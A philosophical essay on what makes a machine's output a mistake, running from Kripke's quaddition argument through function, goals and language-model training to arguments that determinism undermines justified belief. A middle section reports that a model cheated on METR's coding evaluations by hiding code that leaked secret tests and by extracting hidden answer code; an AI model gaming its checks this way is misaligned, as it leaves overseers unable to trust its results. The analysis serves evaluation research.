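This mostly solves the puzzle, because the machine's state determines which symbols it prints, but arithmetic determines whether the equation they express is true. However, an error of functioning presupposes a design, and an error of conclusion presupposes that the symbols mean something. *Miscomputing Individualistically* similarly argues that a system with a dead battery is not miscomputing, because it is not computing at all. A system miscomputes when it violates a computational norm while computing, so one has to know what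 it is computing before judging that it did so incorrectly.

### Kripke's argument about machines

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that facts about the machine alone do not settle what it is computing. His argument begins with a person who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

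x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit quaddition as well as they fit addition. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 and that her memory is sound. But for 125 to be the correct answer to her question, she must also mean addition by "+", and the sceptic asks which fact about her makes this so. That fact has to settle what she ought to say, so a fact about what she will say is not enough, since she may answer wrongly.

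An engineer can work out what an adding machine would do with numbers that nobody has yet typed in, but this does not settle which of its outputs would be mistakes. A machine that stores every number in eight binary digits can hold nothing larger than 255. Given 68 + 57, it outputs 125. Given 200 + 100, it outputs 44, because it has no room for the ninth digit, which is worth 256. It can be described as an adder that goes wrong whenever the sum exceeds 255, or as a faultless device for adding modulo 256, in the way that a clock adds hours modulo 12. Both descriptions fit every output the machine would ever give, and they differ only in which outputs count as mistakes.

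This problem arises at some point for every physical machine, since all have limited memory and eventually break down. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016), which draws on a lecture Kripke gave in 1984, illustrates it with "nultiplication", an operation that gives the product of two numbers if they are less than N and zero otherwise. N is safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so no calculation that anyone will ever run can show whether a calculator multiplies or nultiplies.

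Kripke argues that we cannot identify the correct answer by asking what the machine would print if it never malfunctioned, because malfunctioning is not a physical property. An object malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so a physicist can say only that it malfunctions as an implementation of a particular program. Burgess considers this the most important point in the whole discussion. The eight-bit machine malfunctions as an adder when it drops the ninth digit, but it would malfunction as a device for adding modulo 256 if it kept that digit. The philosopher Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, applies the argument to a computer that starts answering 5 when the numbers are larger than any it has been given before. Calling this a malfunction assumes that the computer was running a program for addition, which is the point in dispute.

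Some philosophers think Kripke overstated the difficulty. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small and natural addition to the usual definition of physical computation lets it escape the argument without becoming circular. The way a machine is built does seem to favour some descriptions over others. Suppose the eight-bit machine has a warning light that comes on whenever it drops a digit. Its builder probably wanted an adder and knew where it would fail. But a clockmaker might also fit a light to mark the start of each new cycle, so the light does not rule out the other reading.

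Determinism plays no part in this argument. If a wheel like Turing's sometimes sticks, we cannot tell from the probability of its sticking whether this is a fault or a random element that somebody designed. Kripke's argument was also first made about a human being, so if it shows that a machine's answers cannot be mistaken, it may show the same about ours.

### The designer's intention

As Kripke pointed out, calculators are usually made by people, who design them to carry out particular calculations. If the makers of the eight-bit machine meant it to add, then 44 is the wrong answer to 200 + 100. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, an object that carries out arithmetic by accident is not by itself a calculator. On this view, a deterministic machine can err because its behaviour can fail to match what its designer intended.

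A designer's intention settles what a system's output means, but whether that output is true depends on the world. For example, a designer who believes that π is exactly 22/7 might build a calculator that uses this value. The numbers it prints count as circumferences because he intended them to. The calculator does exactly what he specified, yet every circumference it prints is slightly too large because π is less than 22/7.

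However, the appeal to designers is hard to sustain as a general account of error. A designer needs a brain, so no human designer can have supplied the standard for human brains. And if we cannot say what makes the designer's own thoughts about addition rather than quaddition, we have explained the machine's standard by something equally puzzling. Kripke's Wittgenstein responds by turning to the community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that we may say a speaker means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. If we extended this to machines, the people who use the eight-bit machine would decide whether it adds. But the proposal only specifies when we are entitled to attribute a meaning. It does not supply the fact that the sceptic asked for, and it is not meant to.

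The makers' intentions are also less useful for determining what counts as a mistake in a neural network than in the square-root program. A programmer wrote every line of that program and could say what each line was for. The engineers who train a network choose its architecture, its data and the feedback it receives, but they do not write the rule it ends up following. They may hope both that its answers will be true and that customers will like them. When customers prefer a false answer, the engineers' intentions may not be definite enough to determine which answers count as mistakes.

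### A history of selection or training

Doctors speak of heart failure even though the heart, if it is a product of evolution, has no designer. The mainstream explanation in the philosophy of biology is that a part's function is the activity for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. A heart that stops pumping therefore fails by a standard that nobody set. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have built theories of representation on the same idea, in which a brain state can be accurate or inaccurate because of the history behind it.

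*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) extends the idea to machines that learn. Training uses feedback from the environment to preserve the features of a network that have good effects and modify the others, much as selection uses such feedback to preserve some traits in a population. If an image classifier has kept a pattern of connections because that pattern led it to label pandas correctly, then the pattern's function is to label pandas, and the classifier makes a mistake when it labels a badger "panda".

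The theory needs some restriction. In 1973, Larry Wright proposed roughly that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. Butlin repeats a well-known counterexample, in which gas leaking from a hose poisons everyone who comes to repair it. The leak persists because of its effects, but poisoning repairmen is not its function. One way to avoid this problem is to recognise only functions that result from natural selection or learning from feedback, because these processes build complex systems that reliably bring about particular outcomes. This excludes the leak, but it does so by listing acceptable kinds of history.

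Burgess is more sceptical and thinks that talk of functions here relies on an ambiguity. The Oxford English Dictionary defines a function as an activity natural to a thing or a purpose intended for it. An artificial heart has the purpose of circulating blood because its inventor gave it that purpose. Evolution has no intentions, so in Burgess's opinion a follower of Darwin can say that a natural heart moves blood, but not that this is what the heart is *for*. Butlin would presumably reply that history itself provides a standard, because it explains why hearts exist. Neither author settles the old dispute over whether an explanation of where something came from can ever establish what it should do.

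Kripke's work raises a further problem, because a training history is finite. Suppose that engineers train a network to add using only numbers below 57. The network would have received the same rewards for quadding, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. It then meets 68 + 57 and prints 5. Nothing in the rewards shows that this is an error. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this argument to language models, which are trained on a finite number of past uses of words. One could reply that the network was supposed to learn addition because the engineers computed the rewards by adding, but this reply relies again on the designer's intention.

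Even without designers, a history of selection may narrow the choice, because it includes the causes of success as well as the successes. Animals with hearts survived because hearts pump blood, not because hearts also make a thumping noise. But this history helps only when the candidates had different effects, and addition and quaddition had the same effects for numbers below 57.

### Why a heart has a function but no goal

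Even if history gives the heart a standard, the heart does not pursue anything. Butlin uses this example to distinguish functions from goals. Both allow us to evaluate what a thing does, but a function belongs to a part or trait, while a goal belongs to a whole system that interacts with its surroundings. His account of goals depends on a distinction between two ways of training a machine.

In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, received an image and assigned a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training program then supplied the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more probable next time. The next image did not depend on AlexNet's answer.

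In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a numerical reward, and the system's output affects what it encounters next. Butlin's main example, DQN, learned to play Atari video games, with the game score as its reward. It kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and it corrected the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Suppose the system can either press a button, which earns no points but opens a room where the next move earns 10, or make a quick move that earns 2 points and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by the whole error. After one visit to the room, the move there has an estimated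 value of 10. The next time the system presses the button, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9, so the button's estimated value becomes 9. The quick move's estimated value never exceeds 2. From then on, the system presses the button because doing so leads to the 10 points, even though the press itself earns nothing.

Butlin thinks that a system has a goal, and is an agent, only if its outputs were shaped by learning that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and that tends to increase reward over a whole episode of interaction. DQN meets this condition, but AlexNet doesn't, because each of AlexNet's answers is right or wrong on its own. The heart doesn't meet it either, because it doesn't learn which beats lead to better opportunities for beating.

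The square-root program is persistent and plastic, which made it goal-directed in the undemanding sense, but by Butlin's standard it has no goal because it has never learned anything. Neither does a robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze. By the same standard, DQN keeps its goal after its engineers stop training it and fix its rule for choosing actions, even though it is then as inflexible as the robot. Another network trained by supervised learning to copy every one of DQN's moves would behave identically but have no goal.

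Many readers will see this last consequence as a reason to reject the account, since the copy would recover from disturbances just as well as the original. Butlin accepts it, along with a similar verdict on "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp and, in his view, would not immediately be an agent. He says he is not trying to define goal-directed behaviour in every sense of the term, so his account need not conflict with the measures that look only at behaviour. However, the account does not fully defend its requirement of learning. Butlin takes this requirement from the philosopher Fred Dretske, grants it for the sake of argument, and admits that there is more to say in its defence. Daniel Dennett objected long ago that evolution or design might serve just as well as learning.

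On Butlin's account, a system has a goal if the consequences of its past actions shaped how it behaves, and a system that now follows a fixed rule can have that history. Once trained, DQN can choose the action with the highest estimate every time, with no chance involved, and it still has a goal on this account.

### Beliefs and the aim of truth

Having a goal such as a high game score is different from being concerned with truth. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that beliefs, by their nature, "aim at truth." A false belief has failed as a belief, whereas a supposition or daydream can be false without anything being wrong with it. Williams used this to explain why people cannot simply decide to believe something. Someone who knew he had given himself a belief regardless of whether it was true could hardly go on regarding it as a belief about how things are.

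A machine that has beliefs can be mistaken by a standard that comes with those beliefs, without a designer having to apply it. It is hard to say which machines have beliefs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, contrasts a person who sees a yard and wrongly thinks there is a dog in it with a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. List would ask whether crediting the machine with beliefs helps to explain its behaviour. He allows that an attribution's usefulness in explaining behaviour may be evidence of beliefs without being what having beliefs consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability to drive.

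It is also unclear whether belief provides a third, independent source of standards. A brain state or a circuit can be true or false only if it is a belief with some definite content, and Kripke's sceptic will ask what gives it that content. On a theory like Millikan's, its history does. Williams's point then explains what it means for a system to have a standard of its own, but we need something else to explain how the system acquired it. Whether a belief determined by prior causes can also be justified is a different problem.

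### What training rewards in a language model

Language models acquire their abilities mainly by predicting text. In the first stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. This is close to supervised learning, since the feedback specifies the correct output, though "correct" here means matching what the writer of the passage wrote.

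Suppose that sentences about the capital of Australia continue with "Canberra" in 70% of the training texts and with "Sydney" in 30% (the figures are invented). A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the penalty rises to 1.39. The model with the lowest penalty repeats the mistake exactly as often as people make it. Keshet accordingly says that the training objective encodes statistical regularities in the use of language rather than what would make a sentence true.

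Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024) that chatbots produce bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. They argued that a chatbot's purpose is to produce text that sounds like human writing. They found the common term "hallucination" misleading because a chatbot that states a falsehood has not misperceived anything and is doing the same thing it does when it states a truth.

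The argument is persuasive about what the first stage of training rewards, but weaker about what the trained model contains. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that natural selection rewards reproduction rather than true belief, yet many animals have fairly accurate beliefs because accuracy helps them survive. Keeping track of the facts might likewise help a model predict text. For example, adding up a column of figures helps to predict the total at the bottom. Even a false continuation can depend on knowing the truth, as when a character in a story deliberately gives a tourist the wrong directions.

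Levinstein and Herrmann regarded it as an open empirical question whether language models have such beliefs. They examined methods that try to read what a model believes from its internal activity, and found that the methods failed in simple ways, for instance when they added a "not" to the sentences. The two papers are therefore less opposed than they look, because a model could be indifferent to truth in what it prints without being indifferent to it in everything it represents. For example, it could represent correctly that Canberra is Australia's capital and still print "Sydney" because its training rewarded it for matching the text.

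Butlin denies that a model with only this first stage of training is an agent, because during training its predictions never change the text it receives next. When the model is in use, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. This makes it look like a system that plans ahead, but its training gave it no opportunity to learn to exploit the effect. Butlin leaves open whether models that later go through reinforcement learning are agents.

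Developers now commonly add a training stage that uses problems whose answers a program can check. For a mathematical problem, the model writes out a solution and receives a reward if its final answer matches the known one. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward depends on these results rather than particular wording, so an early phrase such as "first find the common denominator" is useful only because of what it allows the model to write later.

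On Butlin's account, it is unclear whether the model is an agent, because the answer depends on what counts as an output. If each token is an output, then outputs change the later inputs, and the reward at the end of the sequence favours tokens that led to success. This resembles what he calls Monte Carlo control, in which a system records the total reward that followed each action and comes to prefer actions with higher totals. He regards that as sufficient for agency. If the whole solution is one output, the model faces a series of unrelated problems and receives a score on each. This is closer to a bandit problem, and on his view systems that only solve bandit problems are not generally agents. The case for agency is stronger when the model can run its code, read the error message and try again, because its environment then responds to its outputs.

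Next-token training teaches a model to match existing text, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches it to produce answers that pass a checker. For "What is 68 + 57?" the checker rewards 125 even if most text on the internet gives 135. Passing a checker is much closer to a standard of truth, but it is not the same thing, because a checker can have bugs and a test suite usually covers only some of the cases that matter.

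### Scores for guessing

Even a checker that never misjudges an answer can reward something other than a concern for truth. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of language models, they observed, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 20% chance of being right can then expect 0.2 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it should always guess. If an error costs 3 points, the same guess is worth

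0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2,

and the model should abstain. In general, if p is the probability of being right and c is the cost of an error, guessing pays when p − (1 − p)c is greater than 0, which means when p is greater than c/(1 + c). For a cost of 3 the threshold is 75%.

| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if an error costs 3 | Expected score for abstaining |
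|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

The same answers are true under both scoring rules, but the rules differ on whether a system with a 20% chance of being right does well to offer one. A model that guesses under the lenient rule need not have a false belief, or any belief, about the answer. It may be like a student who fills in every box of a multiple-choice paper because blanks earn nothing. So a confident falsehood can be an error of conclusion and also what the training favoured. Kalai and colleagues recommended telling models the penalty in advance and changing how the main benchmarks are scored, instead of only adding a few more hallucination tests.

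A deterministic program can always answer, or it can answer only when it estimates that its probability of being right is above 0.75. The second policy depends on estimates that match how often the program is actually right, and adding randomness to the program doesn't make those estimates easier to obtain.

### When a score and a solution come apart

The student who fills in every box is still trying to give right answers, but a system can also raise its score by other means. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much this can matter. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had been tracking progress with a figure it calls the 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, then calculates the length of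 task the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by METR's definition, more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. METR (2026) counts it as cheating if a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

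| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the cheating left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Other evidence led METR to think the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

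The model behaved the same way in all three rows, and only the standard differs. By METR's rules, a run that exploited the hidden tests was a failure. If the model's earlier training had rewarded it for passing tests by any available means, the same run was a success by the standard of that training. An observer judging only whether the behaviour was goal-directed might rate it high for pursuing the score and low for doing the task.

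This does not prove that the model was aiming for the score. METR notes that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the behaviour may reflect unclear rules. A cheating run could also have produced a correct answer. If the hidden source code gave the right answer, a model that copied it would have submitted that answer without working it out.

A different test would better separate the goal of scoring well from the goal of being correct. An evaluator could choose a problem that the model has been shown to be able to solve, leave a wrong answer where the model can find it, and set the scoring program to accept only that answer. A deterministic model that knows how the scoring works could then copy the wrong answer to score well, or submit the right answer even though it would be marked wrong.

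## Whether a determined system can believe for reasons

Suppose a deterministic model takes that last test and submits the right answer instead of the planted wrong one. It seems natural to say that the model gave this answer because the evidence supported it. According to an old argument, the evidence can't explain the answer, because the model's earlier state and its input had already fixed it. Philosophers have nearly always made this argument about people. If it works, no machine or person in a deterministic world ever believes anything for a good reason.

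### From Epicurus to Popper

Epicurus directed the argument at people who thought everything happens by necessity. He wrote that such a person cannot criticise anyone who disagrees, because on that view the disagreement was necessary too. *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2019) also discusses a passage from *On Nature* in which Epicurus complains that the believer in necessity argues as though his opponents were themselves responsible for talking nonsense.

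The charge is that determinism might be true, but if it is, nobody can believe it for good reasons. This is different from saying that determinism contradicts itself. Chevarie-Cossette explains the difference with an imaginary student called Tommy. If Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, his believing it makes it false. If he believes that he will not form a single justified belief all day, he may well be right, but then he isn't justified in believing it. The charge against determinism resembles the second case.

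In the 1920s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he had no reason to think his beliefs were true, and so no reason to think his brain was made of atoms. He later withdrew the argument. C. S. Lewis used a version of it against naturalism in *Miracles* (1947), claiming that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. Karl Popper, whom Chevarie-Cossette quotes, called physical determinism "a theory which, if it is true, is not arguable". He thought that if physical conditions explain everything we do, they also explain our impression that an argument has persuaded us, and that impression is an illusion.

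*The Strange Case of Dr. DeVille or, Determinism and Rationality* supports the charge with a thought experiment in which Sam's professor connects him to a machine that produces all his judgements about whether arguments are valid. The machine works without regard to whether those judgements are true, but each of them seems obviously correct to Sam. If he tries to check one by thinking it over, the machine controls the checking too. Many of his judgements may happen to be right, but once Sam knows about the machine, he has no good reason to trust any of them. The paper claims that determinism would put everyone in his position.

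### Causes and grounds

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected at Oxford's Socratic Club in 1948 that Lewis had confused the causes of a belief with its grounds. Suppose someone believes that 783 is divisible by 9. Her ground is that the digits add up to 18, which is divisible by 9. The causes include a teacher who taught her the rule and whatever her neurons were doing when she applied it. Whether the ground is good depends on arithmetic, and no discovery about her neurons could make it worse. Lewis rewrote the chapter for a later edition.

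Others developed the same reply. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972), in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, report A. J. Ayer's observation that a calculating machine obeys causal and logical laws at once. They also quote Adolf Grünbaum, who thought the charge rests on confusing causing a belief with forcing it on someone. Grünbaum pointed out that true and false beliefs both have causes, so merely having a cause cannot be the fault in the false ones. The difference lies in which causes they have, and a person's awareness of the evidence can be one of them. He added that if a belief had no cause, we would have no more reason to accept it than one picked arbitrarily. Boyle and his colleagues opposed determinism and had their own argument against it, but they considered these objections to the traditional argument decisive.

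Patricia Churchland made a similar point in the journal *Mind* in 1981, against the neuroscientist John Eccles. According to Smith's *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, she replied that determinism implies that causes produce people's reasoning, not that people never reason. She compared Eccles to someone who believes that life requires a vital spirit and tells his critics that they must have one, since otherwise they would be dead and unable to argue. Popper, who had written a book with Eccles, replied to her in the same journal two years later. Smith thinks that Churchland misdescribed her opponents, because one can reject determinism by denying that earlier causes are sufficient for free acts, without denying that free acts have causes. But he agrees with her that Eccles assumed what he had to prove, namely that reasoning and causal determination exclude each other.

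The distinction between causes and grounds leaves a difficulty, because a person can have good grounds for a belief that play no part in causing it. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt may believe the defendant is guilty only because he dislikes the man's face, in which case he does not believe it for a good reason. According to Chevarie-Cossette, a reason must play some causal part in a belief for someone to hold the belief for that reason. He takes seriously the worry that physical events in the brain already account for everything a person does, which would leave nothing for reasons to cause. Pointing out that a belief can be both caused and justified does not answer this worry, since the juror's belief is both.

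However, this worry has little to do with determinism. If the physical events in a brain fixed only the probabilities of what came next, reasons would still have no obvious role. Someone can hold that reasons do affect what people believe, perhaps because reasons are realised in physical states, whether or not the world is deterministic.

The philosopher Robert Lockie makes a related argument that does depend on determinism. He argues that if determinism is true, the Big Bang and the laws of nature entirely determine what determinists believe. He says nothing that existed at the Big Bang could justify a belief, so nobody's belief in determinism is based on anything that justifies it. Kearns, in a review of Lockie's book *Free Will and Epistemology*, replies that "entirely determine" has two meanings. The Big Bang may have been sufficient for the belief without being its only cause. Later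 events, such as reading a proof, can also be sufficient for the belief and can justify it.

### Lockie's argument premise by premise

Lockie's *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018) contains the most detailed recent defence of the old charge. Its main argument depends on a duty-based sense of "justified", in which a person is justified in a belief if she has met her intellectual obligations in arriving at it. Lockie's example is a lazy, vain detective who fails to seal a crime scene, contaminates the DNA samples, hardly glances at the witness statements, and then sincerely concludes that a certain suspect did it. Perhaps he couldn't help drawing that conclusion by then, and Lockie agrees that people do not directly control what they believe. But the detective could have investigated properly, so his belief is unjustified.

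Zanetti (2019), in *Determinism and Judgment*, sets out the argument in steps. In slightly different words, they are:

1. If determinism is true, no one can do otherwise than they do.
2. Someone counts as unjustified only if they were able to reason otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, no one counts as unjustified.
4. If no one can count as unjustified, no one is justified either.
5. If no one is ever justified, no one is justified in believing determinism.

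It follows that if determinism is true, belief in it is unjustified. As Kearns points out, it doesn't follow that determinism is false.

Many philosophers reject the first premise because they think people can do otherwise in the relevant sense even if determinism is true. That dispute concerns action as much as belief, and the other premises are open to objection even if the first is correct.

According to the second premise, nobody is at fault for reasoning they could not have avoided. Chevarie-Cossette considers a man in a tinfoil hat who cannot stop believing contradictions. It would be strange to conclude that his beliefs are not irrational. One could explain this by comparing rules of rationality to rules of etiquette or employment. A dean who misses a meeting because of a car accident has an excuse, but he has still missed a meeting his job required him to attend. Chevarie-Cossette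 is reluctant to accept the comparison, because true belief seems valuable in itself and good manners do not. Yet although that difference shows that rationality matters more than etiquette, it doesn't show that a person must be able to meet rational standards in order to fall short of them.

### Being able to and being able not to

The fourth premise extends the argument from people who reason badly to people who reason well. Lockie defends it by analogy, arguing that someone who could not make sense of the idea that something is not red could not use the word "red" either. Similarly, he argues, if determinism leaves no room for unjustified belief, it leaves no room for justified belief.

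Elzein and Pernu (2019), in *To Be Able To, or To Be Able Not To?*, answer that we can understand a concept even if nothing falls under it. We know what non-existence means, for example, even though nothing is non-existent. A determinist can likewise imagine a world in which people fail in their intellectual duties, even if nobody in the actual world does. More importantly, a rational person needs to be able to tell strong evidence from weak evidence, and she can do this without being able to believe something on weak evidence.

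Their main objection concerns the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Lockie relies on. The principle says that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Suppose that determinism is true and that Anna concludes, from the sum of its digits, that 783 is divisible by 9. She could not have concluded otherwise, so by the principle she had no duty to conclude otherwise. This is no threat to her, since the evidence favoured the conclusion she reached. To show that she is unjustified, Lockie would need to show that she had no duty to conclude what she did, and for that he needs a different principle:

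- "Ought" implies "can": if someone ought to do A, they are able to do A.
- "Ought" implies "able not to": if someone ought to do A, they are able not to do A.

Elzein and Pernu accept the first principle for the sake of argument but find the second implausible. People ought to keep their hands out of flames, even though nobody can hold a hand in one for five minutes. The reason is the injury, which would be just as bad whether or not they could bear the pain. Similarly, a person who cannot doubt that 1 + 1 = 2 still has an excellent reason to believe it. The two principles also have different motivations, since it seems unfair to demand the impossible, but it isn't unfair to demand something that a person will do anyway.

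Lockie might defend the second principle by appealing to responsibility, since many philosophers think we are responsible only for what we could have avoided. This would work only if people had no duties where they weren't responsible for what they did. Elzein and Pernu reply with the example of a five-year-old who works out that 5 × 5 = 25. She may be too young to deserve blame for getting it wrong, but she ought to believe the answer because the mathematics supports it.

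Their reply has an awkward consequence when people make mistakes. Suppose that Ben adds the digits of 783 incorrectly and concludes that it is not divisible by 9. If determinism is true and "ought" implies "can", he had no duty to conclude otherwise, and the same goes for everyone who has ever made a mistake. People would have only the intellectual duties they fulfil. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that this makes sense only for a saint. He concludes that someone who denies free will should either admit that people can do otherwise or give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". But a determinist who keeps the principle can still say that Ben's belief is false and rests on an addition error, even if Ben had no duty to avoid either defect.

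Susan Wolf argued for a similar asymmetry in her work on moral responsibility, including *Freedom Within Reason* (1990). In her view, a person deserves blame for acting wrongly only if she could have acted rightly, but she can deserve credit for acting rightly even if she could not have acted wrongly. In one of her examples, two women on different beaches each see a child struggling in the water and swim out to save him. One could have stayed on the beach, while the other understood so clearly why she should go that she could not have done anything else. It would be odd to think less of the second woman for that.

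Wolf's thesis is about responsibility for actions, but it extends naturally to belief. Anna's inability to deny that 783 is divisible by 9 is not a defect if it comes from her grasp of the rule, but it would be if a hypnotist had fixed the belief in her mind, even though the belief is true. The most important part of Wolf's thesis here is therefore the condition that a person act for the right reasons. The thesis does not address the doubt that determined creatures ever have reasons, but it does undermine the idea that they would need a power to go wrong.

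### Huemer's shorter proof

Michael Huemer's proof does without the principle that "ought" implies "able not to", so Elzein and Pernu's objection does not touch it. It also has a bolder conclusion than Lockie's argument, because it is meant to show that determinism is false. Huemer, in *Free Will and Determinism*, recalls that journals rejected it about fifteen times. By "determinism" he means hard determinism, which by his definition leaves people only one thing that they can do at any time and so rules out free will. The proof runs:

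1. We should believe only what is true.
2. If someone should do something, they can do it.
3. If determinism is true, people do everything that they can do.
4. So if determinism is true, people do everything that they should do.
5. So if determinism is true, we believe only what is true.
6. Huemer believes that he has free will.
7. So if determinism is true, he has free will.
8. So determinism is false.

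The argument is valid, and it does not need a belief about free will. Suppose Ben believes that 783 is not divisible by 9. The first five steps imply that if determinism is true, he is right. But 783 is divisible by 9, so it would follow that determinism is false. A single arithmetic mistake would then be enough to refute hard determinism, which is a reason to re-examine the premises.

Huemer defends the first premise as something everyone presupposes when thinking a question through. A critic might say that we should instead believe what the evidence best supports, which may not be true. Huemer answers that the proof would then show that if determinism is true, the evidence best supports believing in free will, which determinists would also be reluctant to accept. This revised conclusion is compatible with determinism, because well-supported beliefs can be false. But the original conclusion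 follows if we add that somebody has at some time believed something against the evidence, which nobody will deny.

Huemer also considers the objection that a determinist would reject the first premise. He replies, correctly, that anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject one of its premises, so the determinist's rejection cannot show that the argument begs the question. The determinist needs a reason independent of determinism to reject the premise.

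After the fault in its stored 2, the square-root program should print 1.4142, but it prints 1.7321. If this "should" implied that the program could have printed 1.4142 in exactly the same state, we could prove that the program is not deterministic. Its code shows that it is deterministic, so the "should" can't imply that. It means only that 1.4142 would meet the standard, not that the program has a duty to print it. Huemer insists that no sense of "should" asks for the impossible, which is plausible for advice and commands. But if "we should believe only what is true" merely states the standard for beliefs, it does not imply that we can always meet that standard, so Huemer's proof works only if thinking commits us to a duty.

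### Whether judging commits a person to duties

Lockie needs a similar commitment. A determinist can accept every step of his argument and reply that beliefs can be justified in other ways. Her belief may rest on good evidence or come from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs. Many philosophers think that reliability can justify a belief even if the believer has fulfilled no duty. Zanetti reports that most specialists in the theory of knowledge now prefer accounts of justification that do not mention obligations, and Lockie accepts that such accounts capture something important. To show that determinism defeats itself, he therefore has to show that the determinist must rely on obligations even to argue for her own view.

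Zanetti tests this by asking whether a person could rationally make a given judgement while denying, or having no opinion on, some further claim. If she could not, the judgement commits her to that claim. A detective cannot rationally conclude that the butler did it while thinking there is no evidence against him. Nor can he comfortably admit that his investigation was careless, since he may then have missed something. But he can conclude that the butler did it, and that he investigated carefully, while denying that he had any obligation to be careful. Judging commits him to having good evidence and to being correct, neither of which is a duty.

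Lockie could reply that all inquiry is subject to one basic duty, to aim at the truth. He calls this the last "ought" and holds that we cannot coherently abandon it, because we could only do so on the ground that we ought to. Zanetti compares inquiry to archery. An archer can aim at the centre of the target, and think that hitting it would be good, without supposing that she is obliged to aim there. Someone can aim at the truth about determinism in the same way. Zanetti adds that even if Lockie were right, the result would be unsettling, because we could not avoid presupposing our own freedom and yet might have excellent evidence that we are not free.

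Lockie (2019), in *Preface to this Special Issue on Free Will and Epistemology*, responds to this general kind of objection. He had seen only abstracts of the papers by Zanetti, Chevarie-Cossette, and Elzein and Pernu when he wrote it, so he does not address their particular arguments. He concedes that critics can easily resist him, at a superficial level, by adopting a notion of justification that involves no "ought", but he doubts that anyone has one ready that could replace the old notion everywhere. A critic who showed that reliability explains some cases of knowledge would still have to explain, without ever appealing to how we ought to reason, why we should accept that theory. He compares his critics to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who proposed to abandon the everyday vocabulary of belief and desire for a new framework, and wrote that "we need only construct it, and move in".

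The comparison is a little unfair to Zanetti, who keeps truth, evidence and correctness and gives up only obligation. Still, Lockie has identified the central disagreement. Suppose a person has established that the evidence strongly favours determinism. Lockie thinks she still has to ask whether she ought to believe it, while Zanetti thinks she has already answered the question that matters. Kearns found Lockie's argument on this point hard to interpret, partly because it is unclear what replacing one kind of justification with another would involve. Zanetti seems to have the better case until someone shows what a person would get wrong by asking only about the evidence.

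### A deterministic proof checker

A reader commenting on *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, a short online summary of Lockie's book, asked why anyone needs freedom to see that 2 + 2 = 4 when a calculator needs none. A program that checks proofs is a better test case than a calculator, because its task is to determine whether some statements support others.

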